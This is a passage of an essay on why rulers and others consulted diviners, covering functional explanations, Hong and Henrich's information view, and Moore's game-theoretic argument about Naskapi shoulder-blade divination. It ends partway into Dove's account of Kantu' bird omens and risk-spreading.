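# What divination did for rulers besides inform them, and whether AI advice does the same

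## What divination is and what it means to explain it by its effects

Divination is the practice of trying to learn about hidden or future things by reading signs, such as the liver of a slaughtered sheep, the cracks in a heated bone, the fall of a handful of sticks, or the positions of the planets at a birth. Most human societies have had some form of it. Kings and emperors asked diviners when to start a war and whom to ally with, and farmers asked where to plant and why they had fallen ill. According to current science, these signs have no causal link to the questions asked, so the answers should be no better than chance.

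Scholars disagree about why people with a great deal to lose kept consulting diviners. Some argue that divination did useful things for groups and their leaders whether or not it was right. Others argue that people divined because they thought it worked. The dispute is also relevant today because leaders and officials have begun to put questions to language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. These systems may do some of what diviners did for their clients, regardless of how often the answers are right.

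### A narrow and a broad sense

Dictionaries usually define divination as learning hidden things by "supernatural" means. Hong (2025) objects in *Divination* that many societies draw no line between the natural and the supernatural. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa regarded witchcraft as an ordinary event. Hong therefore draws the line from outside these societies, using what science now accepts, and distinguishes two senses.

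In the narrow sense, divination is communication with gods, spirits or ancestors, as when a Greek seer inspects a sacrificed animal's liver for a god's answer. The broad sense also includes any other method of getting information with no scientifically plausible mechanism, even if nobody thinks a god sent the sign. Hong's example is a Chinese numerical method for predicting the sex of an unborn child from the mother's age and the month of conception.

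Hong classifies a method as divination by its mechanism, not its accuracy. Folk methods that go by the mother's food cravings also do no better than chance, but Hong excludes them because a biological link is conceivable. Anthropologists have sometimes called genetic tests and algorithmic predictions divination as a criticism. By Hong's criterion, the word does not fit a language model either, because the model's training text has ordinary causal connections to the world. If AI advice resembles divination, it must do so in its effects on the people who use it.

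### Explaining a practice by its effects

A functional explanation is the claim that a practice persists because of an effect it has, which its users need not intend or know about. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) gives the template: X has the function F if and only if X is there because it does F. Because an effect comes after its cause, the explanation has to rely on the effects of earlier instances of X. Hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts, so the pumping of past hearts helps to explain why animals have hearts today. A functional explanation of a custom also needs a comparable process of selection or reinforcement.

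Without one, there is only a useful side effect. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that a knife can tighten a loose screw, but that nobody would explain why knives exist that way.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, pressed this demand hardest in the early 1980s, chiefly against Marxists who explained institutions by their benefits to the ruling class. He argued that such explanations must show how the benefit feeds back to keep the institution going, not just that someone benefits. According to Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, Elster reserved the term "functional explanation" for effects that people neither intend nor recognize and that something like natural selection sustains. If a king keeps diviners because he has noticed that their verdicts quiet his opponents, he is acting on a purpose, and Elster would call that an intentional explanation.

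Jackson prefers a looser usage that includes both effects people plan and effects they notice later and decide to keep. That seems better suited to rulers, who could often notice such effects. The looser usage still requires a feedback process, but it allows more kinds. For example, Omar Khayyam Moore's argument that Naskapi hunters gained by randomizing requires either that camps that divined fared better than camps that did not, or that hunters noticed the gain. An argument about kings may require only that the treasury kept paying diviners who were useful.

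Another difficulty, which Jackson raises, is that some other institution might perform the same function equally well. A coin, for example, randomizes as well as a shoulder blade and costs less. So even good evidence that divination served a function doesn't explain why people used divination rather than something else.

### Four functions, and what each predicts

**Randomizing** means letting a process unrelated to anyone's preferences or past success choose the action. It helps against an opponent who can learn one's habits, so game theorists recommend a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions with fixed probabilities so that nobody can predict the choice. If divination randomized decisions, people's choices after a reading should be unrelated to what they wanted beforehand or where they last succeeded. Readings that repeatedly favoured last season's best ground would be evidence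 against this explanation.

**Coordination** means getting several people to act on one plan when each would follow it if the others did. If divination serves this purpose, its result should be public, and everyone should follow it, including people who had hoped for a different one. A private reading could not coordinate people, however accurate its owner thought it was.

**Blame-shifting** means reducing the blame a decision-maker receives for a bad outcome by having someone or something else decide or advise. If divination works this way, leaders who obeyed the signs and failed should be treated more leniently than leaders who failed on their own judgement. In *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer compares politicians who invoke "the science" to diviners, since both can shift responsibility for a choice.

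**Legitimation** makes a decision or a ruler acceptable to those affected, whether or not the decision is good. When a comet appeared in 44 BCE, shortly after the murder of Julius Caesar, his heir Octavian presented it as Caesar's soul rising to heaven. If divination served to legitimate, we would expect its verdicts to seldom oppose the ruler, and we would expect him to announce them to an audience that believes in them.

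These predictions partly conflict. A procedure that nearly always agrees with the king is not random with respect to his wishes, so a case that strongly supports legitimation is poor evidence for randomizing. Coordination is compatible with both, because a rigged signal coordinates people just as well as an honest one if they don't find out it is rigged. Blame-shifting works only if people think the leader followed the signs rather than arranged them. Even where a prediction holds, it shows only that the effect exists. Explaining divination by that effect also requires an answer to Elster's question about feedback.

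### The information view

Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, think most of this literature starts from a mistaken premise. On their account, divination is what it appears to be, a technique people use to get accurate information because they mistakenly believe it supplies some. They quote Boyer's complaint that scholars have explained divination by "everything one could think of, except as an attempt to acquire accurate information".

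Their case rests largely on the trouble people take over readings, which would be unnecessary if they merely wanted some answer. Clients pay for readings, and pay more for a diviner with a good reputation. People also check the results. Greek generals repeated their sacrifices before important decisions, Nupe diviners in Nigeria threw their shells two or three times, and the Tiv, also in Nigeria, were satisfied only when at least four signs agreed.

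Hong and Henrich add four months of fieldwork in southwest China among the Yi of Sichuan and the Wa of Yunnan, farming peoples who have access to hospitals but keep much of their traditional culture. Villagers there go to a diviner to find lost cattle, to learn the sex of an unborn child or, most often, to identify the spirit behind an illness so that they can sacrifice the right animal to it. Of 76 villagers interviewed, 96% thought some diviners were better than others. Hong and Henrich report 16 villagers' answers about seeing several diviners, and all 16 likened it to seeing several doctors. The Yi also have a procedure for checking a diviner's answer. One diviner stirs an egg yolk into water and reads from the bubbles which animal to offer. A doubtful client then goes to another diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads from the cracks whether that offering will work. If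 the cracks are unfavourable, the client starts again.

They also asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination or magic works. The average answer was 64%, but answers varied widely; 83% of respondents gave a figure above one half, while 9% said it never works. The average deserves little weight because the question combined divination with magic, and because the answers may have been lowered by its wording, which used a Chinese word that also means "superstition", and by the interviewer, who was a Han Chinese from the United States. The answers do indicate that these villagers treat divination as a fallible instrument, like medicine, and shop around for the practitioner most likely to be right. This attitude is hard to reconcile with the idea that they consult diviners for comfort or social harmony and do not mind whether the answer is true. A later article, *Instrumentality,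 empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025), describes practitioners who evaluate outcomes and refine their methods over time.

It is less clear how far this applies to rulers. A villager with a sick child wants a correct diagnosis and has no army to encourage or rivals to outwit. The fieldwork is good evidence about the motives of people with private troubles, whereas the four functions mostly concern public decisions.

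### How a useless method keeps its reputation

Hong and Henrich built a simulation to find out when people who care about accuracy would fail to notice that a method of divination is inaccurate. Each simulated person's belief about how often the method works is a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on α, the weight of evidence for the method, and β, the weight of evidence against it. The average belief is α/(α+β). To decide whether to use the method, the person draws a random value p from this distribution and goes ahead if p × b > c, where b is the benefit of a good outcome and c is the cost of the consultation. People update α and β from their own experience, other people's reports and seeing others use the method. They never check whether it does better than chance. Hong and Henrich defend this assumption by arguing that many problems go away on their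 own, and that people then credit the memorable ritual that came just before.

Three things push belief above the true success rate, and one is a strong starting belief. When the true rate was 0.1, increasing the initial α from 1 to 10 and then to 20 raised the average belief from 0.11 to 0.22 and then to 0.34. Every generation begins with the same starting belief, so experience never fully removes its effect.

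People also talk less about failures than successes, which makes a method seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a method for answering yes-or-no questions is right 50 times in 100 by luck, and people report every success but leave out 60% of the failures. A listener then hears of 50 successes and 20 failures, and concludes that the method works 71% of the time.

The last is misreading what other people do. When a method's benefit is ten times its cost, anyone who gives it better than a one-in-ten chance of working will use it, and onlookers may wrongly assume that a sceptical user is convinced it works. By itself, this misreading had little effect in the simulation, where the average estimate of the method's success rate was about 0.14 and the true rate was 0.1.

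A simulation of this kind shows that false confidence can last, but not that it lasted among the Yi for these reasons. It still matters to the functional claims, because it shows how divination could persist without benefiting anyone. A functionalist can therefore no longer argue that divination must have been useful because it survived.

The simulation's result depends heavily on the starting belief, which itself needs explaining. Hong and Henrich allow that culture alone might supply it. Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, points instead to what he calls ostensive detachment, a feature of divination in many societies. The diviner makes a show of not being the author of the verdict, attributing it to a cracked bone, a dead chicken or a spirit. Listeners are therefore less likely to suspect that someone's interests have shaped the answer, and they trust it more than a neighbour's opinion.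 Mercier and Boyer, in *Truth-making institutions*, extend the argument to oaths and ordeals, and ground it in the mental habits by which people guard against deception. Hong supplies supporting cases from the Gisu of Uganda, who prefer diviners who live too far away to have heard the local gossip, and from Chagga-Rombo clients on Kilimanjaro, who consult diviners in other villages.

Boyer's account covers coordination as well as persuasion. A verdict about who caused a misfortune creates winners and losers. In his view, a verdict that seems impartial gives people a focal point, an obvious option to converge on, and almost everyone loses little by doing so. He therefore combines a version of the information view with a coordination theory.

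### Do the functions need believers?

Hong and Henrich concede that divination almost certainly has some of the social effects that others attribute to it. But they argue that most of those effects occur only if people already put some faith in the answers, so the explanation has to start with belief.

Hong illustrates this with the Yongzheng Emperor, who ruled China in the eighteenth century and was suspected of usurping the throne. When the muddy Yellow River ran unusually clear, he announced that his late father was signalling approval from heaven. We don't know what the emperor himself thought, but the announcement made sense only if his audience took such signs seriously, since it would otherwise have invited mockery.

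The argument is right about legitimation and mostly right about blame-shifting, but it is weaker for the other two functions. A coin toss can settle which football team kicks off even though no player thinks the coin knows anything, because each side needs only to expect the other to abide by the result. Randomizing requires even less, only that the person act on the result. Belief helps by keeping a hunter from overruling an unwelcome answer, but habit or a rule might do the same. Belief also doesn't have to be wholehearted. Ryan McKay and colleagues propose, in a paper the NOMIS Foundation describes in *A motley of attitudes* (2026), that people approach magic and divination with a shifting mixture of conviction, doubt and imagination. That fits the Yi figures rather well.

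Functionalists reply more generally that why people do something is a separate question from what effects it has. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, argued in 1895 that one must investigate the cause of a social fact separately from its function. For example, a general may sacrifice a sheep only to learn the god's will, and the sacrifice may also lead his army to march in better order.

Hong cites the Azande poison oracle as evidence that people want accuracy, but under simple assumptions its procedure is also a good randomizer. The questioner gives poison to a fowl and asks the oracle to kill it if the accused is guilty. He then reverses the question for another fowl, so a guilty verdict stands only if the first bird dies and the second lives. The second test is meant to check that the result comes from the oracle and not just from the strength of the poison. Suppose that each bird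 dies with probability p, independently of the other. A death followed by a survival has probability p(1−p), and the opposite sequence, which clears the accused, has probability (1−p)p. The two valid verdicts are therefore equally likely, however strong the poison. John von Neumann later recommended the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin.

This does not meet Elster's demand for evidence that the Azande kept the double test *because* its verdicts were even-handed, but it does show that the information view and a functional account can both be true of one practice. The two accounts imply different outcomes when a better source of information becomes available. Many Yi villagers, for example, now prefer the hospital, where a doctor can see inside the body with a scan. If people wanted only accuracy from divination, it should give way wherever such a rival appears. If a social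 effect also sustained it, it should last longest where the group still needs that effect and has found no other way to produce it.

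## Naskapi hunters and the cracked shoulder blade: divination as a randomizer

The best-known example of divination as a randomizer comes from caribou hunters in Quebec and Labrador. Older books call these people the Naskapi and the Montagnais, and many of their descendants now call themselves Innu. In 1957 the American social scientist Omar Khayyam Moore published an article, *Divination: A New Perspective*, in which he suggested that the hunters did better by following directions read from a burnt bone than they would have by using their own judgement. The hunters could have benefited without knowing it, but by Elster's standard the benefit would explain the ritual only if it also helped to keep the ritual going. Moore's claim rests on fairly definite assumptions about how hunters and caribou behave, which critics can check.

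### Reading the bone

Moore took his facts from *Naskapi* (1935), a book by the American anthropologist Frank Speck. A hunter cleaned the flesh from an animal's shoulder blade, let the bone dry and held it briefly over hot coals until cracks and burnt spots formed. He read the marks as a map of the surrounding country, and the hunting party set off in the direction they indicated. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, quoted in the blog post *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019), the hunter held the bone in an orientation fixed beforehand. This rule matters for Moore's argument because without it the hunter could have turned the bone until the cracks pointed somewhere he liked.

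The hunters had their own explanation of why this worked. According to *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (Barrett and Doughty, 1999), a loose retelling of Moore, they believed the dead caribou's soul stayed in the bone, escaped through the crack and went straight back to the living herd, so the hunters only had to follow it.

Hunters turned to the bone mainly when game was scarce. Moore, following Speck, reported that a camp short of food might consult it every three or four days. The Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, a catalogue entry for a burnt bone in the Speck collection, reports that the Montagnais of Lake St. John also consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters. At Speck's request, one of them burned and read three bones, apparently from sheep. He found approaching trouble in one, the return of good fortune in another, and money in the third.

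Randomizing wouldn't help with questions like these. Being unpredictable gives no advantage against the weather, and a forecast of money doesn't tell anyone where to go. The information view easily explains these uses, and the simplest assumption is that people wanted information about caribou too. Moore could accept that, since he was describing an effect and not a motive. But his argument covers only one use of the bone, so something else must explain why people burned bones for the other uses.

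A hunter may also have had a direction in mind before he put the bone over the fire, for example because he had dreamt of a particular lake. *A Dreamer's Notes* (2023), a blog, quotes Speck's description of the hunter's "Great Man", a soul-spirit whose wishes the hunter learned mainly through dreams.

### Moore's argument, step by step

Two student summaries of Moore's article, in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1957*, set out most of the reasoning. It can be reconstructed like this:

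1. Left to their own judgement, hunters go back to places where they have recently killed game.
2. Caribou learn to stay away from places where people have hunted them.
3. Hunters who rely on past success therefore tend to arrive where the caribou no longer are.
4. People cannot make their choices random just by trying. They need an outside aid, such as a table of random numbers.
5. A heated shoulder blade is such an aid, because the cracks depend on things like the structure of the bone and the temperature of the fire, and have nothing to do with what the hunters want or where they last succeeded.
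6. The hunters go where the cracks indicate.

If all of this holds, a camp that used the bone would eat better than one that relied on memory. Moore offered the idea as a supplement to existing theories of magic. He also suggested that Chinese tortoise-shell divination and the Azande poison oracle might randomize behaviour in a similar way.

Psychologists have since found plenty of evidence that people are bad at being random. When asked to make up a series of coin tosses, for example, most people switch between heads and tails too often. But hunters may not need to be that random. A human opponent who kept records could exploit such a slight pattern, whereas a caribou that merely avoids places where it met people last week could not. Hunters who deliberately varied their routes might have been unpredictable enough without the bone.

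One of the student summaries adds that hunters who spread out over their territory will not use up the game in one place. This is reasonable, but spreading out doesn't require randomness. Hunters who alternated between two valleys on a fixed schedule would spread the killing just as evenly. Only the claim that caribou avoid hunters gives a reason to randomize.

### What a random choice is worth

A simple game-theory model shows when randomizing helps and by how much. Suppose a hunting party and a caribou herd each go to one of two grounds every day, and neither knows where the other will go. If both go to ground A, the richer one, the party kills 2 caribou. If both go to ground B, it kills 1. If they go to different grounds, it kills none.

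Let p be the probability that the hunters choose A. If the herd is at A, they kill 2p caribou a day on average. If it is at B, they kill 1 − p. A herd that has adapted to the hunters' habits will be wherever the average is lower, so the hunters can count only on the smaller of the two. They make the smaller number as large as possible by setting the two equal. Solving 2p = 1 − p gives p = 1/3, so their best mixed strategy is to choose A a third of the time, which averages 2/3 of a caribou a day wherever the herd goes.

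| Hunters' rule | Average if the herd is at A | Average if the herd is at B | Assured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A two times in three | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A one time in three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The hunters should go to the poorer ground, B, more often because the herd loses more animals when they find it at A. A well-adapted herd therefore spends two days in three at B, and the hunters have to look for it there.

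Always going to A, the richer ground, is disastrous once the herd has adapted. Any random device does better, but how much better depends on its odds. A fair coin assures only 1/2, and a bone whose cracks indicated A nine times in ten would assure only 1/10, hardly better than always going to A. To do at least as well as a fair coin, a device must send the hunters to A between a quarter and half of the time.

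Moore realized that a shoulder blade is not a fair device, since some parts of it crack more easily than others. He answered that the Naskapi often moved camp, so the same crack would point to different places. Suppose the cracks indicate north seven times in ten, and ground A lies north of one camp and south of the next. If the hunters spend equal time at both camps, they go to A half the time overall. Moving camp therefore helps, but only by matching the odds of a fair coin, which is still not the best mix. If the herd also learned what to expect from each camp separately, the hunters would do worse than with a coin. They could count on 0.3 at the first camp and 0.6 at the second, an average of 0.45.

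Nothing in the ritual would push the odds towards one in three, because nobody knew that was the target. Selection could have produced those odds only if there were many camps with different customs and a steady difference in how well they ate, and there is no sign of either. Under those conditions, camps whose customs happened to give better odds might have thrived, and others might have copied them.

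A bigger problem is that all these figures assume the herd responds to the hunters. Suppose the caribou follow the food and the snow, and are at A on half of all days whatever the hunters do. Then a party that always goes to A averages 1 caribou a day, while a party that uses the "best" mix still averages only 2/3. The hunters who randomize give up a third of their meat to guard against a response that the herd doesn't make.

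Hunters also have information that the game leaves out, such as fresh tracks. If tracks show the right ground four times in five, a party that follows them averages 1.6 when the herd is at A and 0.8 when it is at B. Even against a fully adapted herd, it therefore averages at least 0.8, which is more than the best random mix gets. Randomizing is better only when the hunters' clues are right less than two times in three, so Moore's argument works best for a camp that has lost track of the caribou altogether.

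### Vollweiler and Sanchez against Moore

Editors repeatedly reprinted Moore's article, and introductory anthropology textbooks discussed it extensively, according to Vollweiler and Sanchez's *Divination: "Adaptive" From Whose Perspective?* (1983). Vollweiler and Sanchez reject almost all of its factual claims. They argue that the hunters did not randomize their behaviour, that caribou populations did not rise and fall with human predation, and that people do not appear to have kept the practice for its ecological advantage.

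They also deny that the problem is limited to this example. In their view, no cross-cultural evidence shows that random devices in divination lead people to randomize how they get their food. Later work on Bornean farmers and bird omens tried to supply such evidence. They conclude that people manipulate divination, so personal choice affects the result, explicitly or implicitly.

If they are right about manipulation, Moore's argument is seriously weakened even if the cracks were perfectly random, because the benefit depends on where the hunters actually went. In the two-ground game, suppose that the bone has the ideal odds, but the hunters obey it only half the time and otherwise go to A, where they wanted to go anyway. They then go to A two times in three, and their assured average falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

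Even a little cheating can spoil the randomization. If hunters burn a second bone whenever the first sends them away from A, and always obey the second, their chance of going to A rises from 1/3 to 5/9 and their assured average falls to 4/9. They would do better to toss a coin, even though every bone they burned had the right odds.

Second readings did happen. *Mackosi'kwe's Baskets*, by Margaret Bruchac, describes Speck's visit in August 1938 to Mackosi'kwe, a skilled reader of bones on the Maniwaki reserve in Quebec. Before he left for home, she read a deer's shoulder blade for him and then a hare's. We can't infer how hunters behaved from one session for a departing guest outside Naskapi country, and the second bone may have been a check, like the repeated sacrifices of the Greek generals.

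But sincere checking distorts the odds as well. Suppose that hunters accept an answer only when two bones agree, and start again when they differ. With a bone that indicates A one time in three, two bones agree on A with probability 1/9 and on B with probability 4/9. So the hunters now go to A only one time in five, and their assured average falls to 0.4. The habits that Hong and Henrich cite as evidence that people cared about accuracy are therefore bad for Moore's theory in a quite mechanical way. (The Azande double test, with its even odds, escapes this, and so does a fair coin.)

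Manipulation need not be dishonest. A heated bone can show several cracks and burnt patches, and the person reading it has to decide which ones matter. If he has seen tracks by the river, or dreamt about the river, he may sincerely believe the mark on the river side is the important one.

Adrian Tanner spent time around 1970 with hunting groups of the Mistassini Cree, western neighbours of the Naskapi with a similar form of bone divination. The Field Museum entry notes that his book *Bringing Home Animals* (1979) interprets the practice differently from Speck. Tanner places divination among the religious ideas through which Cree hunters understand animals, and these hunters also have a great deal of practical knowledge about where animals are likely to be. Moore's argument requires the bone to break the link between past experience and the next hunt, but it does not do so if the reader interprets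 the marks using what he already knows.

If the best available clue quietly guides the reading, the hunters should get more meat than they would from a strictly random one, given how valuable tracks are in the game above. They might also have used the bone only as a tiebreaker, when two places seemed equally promising. Moore's effect would then survive in a weak form, but it would still be unclear why they needed a bone to break the tie.

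### Whether caribou avoid hunters

Vollweiler and Sanchez's claim is about caribou numbers, while Moore's argument is mainly about where caribou go. A herd could stay the same size for a century and still learn to avoid a valley with hunters in it. So the claim is stronger evidence against the idea that randomizing prevented overhunting than against the idea that it kept caribou from learning to avoid hunters. It does weaken the second idea somewhat, though indirectly, because if people killed only a small share of the herd, most caribou would seldom have met a hunter and would have had little chance or need to learn.

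The evidence on caribou numbers seems broadly consistent with Vollweiler and Sanchez. Scientific data and the traditional knowledge of northern peoples both show barren-ground caribou numbers rising and falling over cycles of roughly forty to seventy years. Commonly proposed causes include fires, weather and overgrazed tundra. Fur-trade records from northwest Ontario suggest that too few people lived there in the early nineteenth century for hunting alone to have caused a decline in moose and caribou.

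*Effects of environmental features and sport hunting on caribou migration* modelled how female caribou travelled through Noatak, federal land in northwestern Alaska. Local people thought that visiting sport hunters were disrupting the migration, and the government had closed the land to those hunters largely for that reason. In the models, the visitors' hunting did not appear to affect whether caribou could pass through the area. But the analysis did not rule out brief or small-scale effects that could make caribou harder for local hunters to find.

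Those effects matter most to Moore's argument, because a Naskapi party wanted to know which valley to try this week. People who live off caribou also believed that the animals react to hunting, which is some evidence that they do. But the caribou in Noatak moved in something close to a random walk. Such animals are hard to find, but a hunter gains nothing by wandering randomly too, because randomizing helps only against an animal whose movements depend on the hunter's.

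In winter, the George River caribou herd of Quebec and Labrador, in the region where the Naskapi hunted, seeks out limited areas with little snow, where predators are less of a risk. Hunters could learn where those areas are, and caribou hunting across the north depended on detailed knowledge of seasonal ranges, migration routes and terrain that could trap a herd. This suggests that the assumption that past success misleads hunters was often wrong. A place with thin snow last January may well have thin snow this January, in which case a hunter who returns there is using good evidence.

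### Divination as a response to crisis

Vollweiler and Sanchez's alternative connects divination with times of crisis. Barrett and Doughty do too, though they side with Moore. They say that hunters who ran short of game kept returning to their traditional grounds with "increasingly disastrous results", until consulting the bone broke the habit and saved them. They also say that the Naskapi used the ritual only in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the readings about weather and money in Speck's material. For hunting, though, writers generally agree that the Naskapi used the bone when food was short.

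This timing creates a problem for Moore. A mixed strategy works only if hunters use it for all or most hunts. If they go to A by habit nine days in ten and use an ideal bone on the tenth, they still go to A 93% of the time, and an adapted herd can safely stay at B.

The bone does help on the rare days when the hunters consult it. With the herd settled at B, it sends them there two times in three, and they average 2/3 of a caribou instead of nothing. But they would average a whole caribou if they simply switched to B after A failed. When a place fails, the hunters need to go somewhere else, but their choice doesn't have to be unpredictable. With dozens of possible places to go, switching is less simple, and the bone may then have been a handy way to pick one.

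The timing of readings could also have made the bone seem more useful than it was. People consulted it when hunting was at its worst, and for those who survive such a stretch, hunting usually improves. The next successful hunt would then follow a reading even if the reading had contributed nothing. Hong and Henrich make much the same point about problems that go away on their own. This should make us wary of the idea, prominent in Barrett and Doughty's version, that the magic visibly worked and only the explanation was missing.

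The hunters also did not think of scarcity as a contest with a clever animal. *A Dreamer's Notes* describes an East Cree belief that hunters succeed only when the animals consent and allow themselves to be taken out of friendship. A similar belief persisted in 2013, when the provincial government banned caribou hunting in Labrador after caribou numbers collapsed. According to *Is Another Cosmopolitics Possible?*, experienced Innu hunters and elders saw the decline as a symptom of the Innu's worsening relationship with Kanipinikassikueu, the master of the caribou. Their communities refused to accept the ban.

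A functional explanation is compatible with this, since users may be wrong about why a practice helps them. But the hunters are less likely to have kept the ritual because they noticed its benefit. Hunters who thought an empty valley meant an offended spirit would not have been looking for a connection between predictable hunting and wary caribou. That leaves Moore with a more demanding explanation, that camps using the bone did better and spread their customs without anyone knowing why.

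In a crisis, the bone may also have helped a camp reach agreement. Georg Henriksen's *Hunters in the Barrens* describes how Naskapi families in Labrador followed scattered herds across a semi-barren plateau through the winter, with joint hunts and shared meat central to their lives. A hungry camp that argued for two days about where to go would be in trouble. If everyone accepted the bone's reading, it could end the argument. A reading that a respected elder had influenced would work just as well, provided that nobody objected, so evidence of manipulation is much less damaging to this idea than to Moore's. However, good evidence that camps used the bone this way is also lacking.

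### Henrich's revival of the argument

Moore's idea reached a new audience through Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Henrich used it to support the general thesis that cultures can accumulate useful practices that no individual designed or understands. He called the bone a "crude randomizing device" that kept hunters from following their own biases, according to Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* (2016).

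Henrich adds that hunters' faith in the ritual keeps them from overruling it. If they understood that the bone could not locate caribou, they would probably drop the ritual, follow their intuitions, and become predictable again. This is a clever answer to the problem of hunters who ignore unwelcome readings, but it works only if hunters did obey the readings, which Vollweiler and Sanchez had denied three decades earlier.

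The book's other main example in the *Nautilus* article is a custom whose benefit can be checked. Manioc, a starchy root, contains cyanide-producing compounds, and the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process it over several days by scraping, grating, washing, boiling and waiting. Someone who skipped the later steps would get rid of the bitter taste and notice nothing wrong, but her family could develop chronic cyanide poisoning years afterwards. Chemists can measure the poison and doctors can recognize the disease, so we know that the custom does something useful that its users may not understand. Nobody has measured a corresponding benefit for the shoulder blade. The argument shows only that the bone could have helped, given the right sort of caribou and sufficiently obedient hunters.

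Henrich's later simulation with Hong weakens the case further. The survival of the Naskapi ritual was the main reason to suspect a hidden benefit, and the simulation makes that survival much weaker evidence than it seemed in 1957. It doesn't rule out that a burnt bone sometimes randomized a hunt.

The writer Gwern Branwen has conjectured that Moore was recasting secret wartime operations research as anthropology. That would explain why his account fits game theory so neatly, but we still wouldn't know whether the hunters randomized.

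### What records would settle it

Vollweiler and Sanchez also ask whether the adaptive claim could be falsified. As usually stated, it would be difficult to falsify. An unsuccessful hunt does not count against it, because a mixed strategy often fails on a given day, and the Naskapi might have survived without divination, so their survival is not evidence for it either. With the right records, though, the claim would be quite easy to test.

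A useful record would list, for each hunt, where the hunters wanted to go before the reading, what the diviner saw in the cracks, where the hunters went, what they killed, and where they had last been successful. The most informative days would be those when the reading differed from the hunters' plan. If the hunters usually followed their plan on those days, they did not randomize. If they usually followed the reading, one could compare their kills with those from similar days when they followed their own plan. Tracking collars on the caribou would show whether the animals moved away from recently hunted places.

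Suppose that hunters following their own plan succeed one time in three, and that following the bone raises this to one in two, an enormous effect. It would take about 135 hunts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. A camp that read a bone every three or four days would need more than a year of continuous food shortage to reach 135 hunts guided by the bone. This suggests that hunters could not easily have learned from experience whether the bone helped, even if it did.

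One part of the argument, the randomness of the cracks, would be easy to test. Someone could heat a few hundred caribou shoulder blades over coals and measure which way the cracks run. The three burnt bones from Speck's collection are no help because they probably came from sheep, and two have broken since Speck published pictures of them. Nobody seems to have published a record that pairs bone readings with actual hunts, so Moore's explanation is possible but unproven for the Naskapi.

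## Kantu' farmers and bird omens: randomizing against an uncertain climate

Moore's argument depends on caribou learning to avoid hunters. The American anthropologist Michael Dove made a similar argument about rice farmers in Borneo, whose main problem was the weather. The Kantu' of West Kalimantan, an Indonesian province, chose their fields by watching for omen birds. Dove, who studied them in the 1970s, concluded that the omens carried no information about the land, but that following them still protected villages from floods and droughts. The weather doesn't adapt to farmers' habits, so the protection had to come from something other than unpredictability.

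### How a household chose its plot

The Kantu' practised shifting cultivation, also called swidden or slash-and-burn farming. Each year a household cleared a new patch of forest, burned the cut vegetation, and grew rice and other crops there for one season. Cognition and Culture's *Random choice among the Kantu, swidden agriculturalists of Kalimantan* quotes an essay in the magazine *Aeon* in which Michael Schulson described how they chose the site. The farmer walked through the forest until he found the right combination of birds, and made his field there. Seven species counted, among them the scarlet-rumped trogon and the rufous piculet, a small woodpecker. It also mattered whether a bird was on the farmer's left or right.

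The Kantu' regarded these birds as God's sons-in-law. According to Klenk (2008) in *Listening to the Birds*, an essay on forestry ethics that summarizes Dove's 1993 study of the omens, they reasoned that the major deities know the future and, being benevolent, try to share it with people through natural events. Sather (1985), in *Iban Agricultural Augury*, describes a similar belief among the Iban, close relatives of the Kantu', for whom omens are the main way gods and spirits make their will known. The farmers therefore believed they were getting information, as Hong and Henrich would expect. Dove's claim concerns an effect the farmers did not have in mind.

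### Looking for information in the omens

Dove first guessed that the birds were ecological indicators, which was sensible because some bird signs are. In *Listen Carefully to the Voices of the Birds*, Wyndham and Park (2018) collected 598 bird signs from 123 ethnolinguistic groups and concluded that their meanings are not entirely arbitrary. For example, Arrernte speakers in Australia know to look for ripe fruit when they see a western bowerbird near fig trees. If trogons preferred good soil, a farmer who followed them would grow more rice, regardless of his religious beliefs.

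According to Schulson, Dove followed Kantu' farmers as they took omens, measured each household's harvest, and saw no correlation between the birds and the success of the crop. The rules for reading the omens were so intricate, and depended so much on small details of each encounter, that it is hard to see how they could have reflected conditions on the land.

Iban omens suggest that such rules come from what bird calls sound like to people. To the Iban, the crested jay's rapid cry sounds like the crackle of burning tinder, so they hope to hear it before they burn their fields. To some of them, the alarm call of Diard's trogon sounds like blood rattling in the throat of a dying animal, which makes it a popular omen among hunters. There is no reason to expect meanings based on these resemblances to match drainage or soil.

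Harvests are a rather imprecise test, though. A flood can ruin a field on the best soil in the valley, so omens that were slightly correlated with soil quality might show no relation to harvests over a few seasons.

The birds are also not spread evenly over the land, even if the meanings of their calls are arbitrary. Mongabay's *Indigenous schools ensure next generations protect Borneo's omen birds* (2025) reports that the Iban believe omen birds need healthy, intact forest to thrive. A farmer who walks until he meets such birds may therefore tend to end up in older forest. The omens would then push the whole village towards one kind of land, even though they were useless as forecasts, while Dove's argument depends on them spreading farms across different kinds.

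### Spreading the risk

The Kantu' planted in primary forest, in swamps and on river floodplains, and their harvests varied widely. Floods threatened the floodplain, droughts threatened the primary forest, and pests appeared in some years but not others. Nobody could predict what a given year would bring.

A small example shows the benefit of planting in different places. Suppose a village has 20 households, and each can plant by the river or on a hill. A field yields 10 baskets of rice if the crop survives. On average, one year in five brings a flood that destroys every crop by the river, one brings a drought that destroys every crop on the hill, and the other three are good in both places. One year's weather doesn't change the odds for the next. In a village that copies, every household plants wherever rice did best last year, so they all plant in the same place. In a village that scatters,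 ten households plant in each place. The table shows how much rice each household has if the village shares its harvest equally.

| Where the households plant | Ordinary year | Flood year | Drought year | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by the river | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| All on the hill | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ten on each | 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

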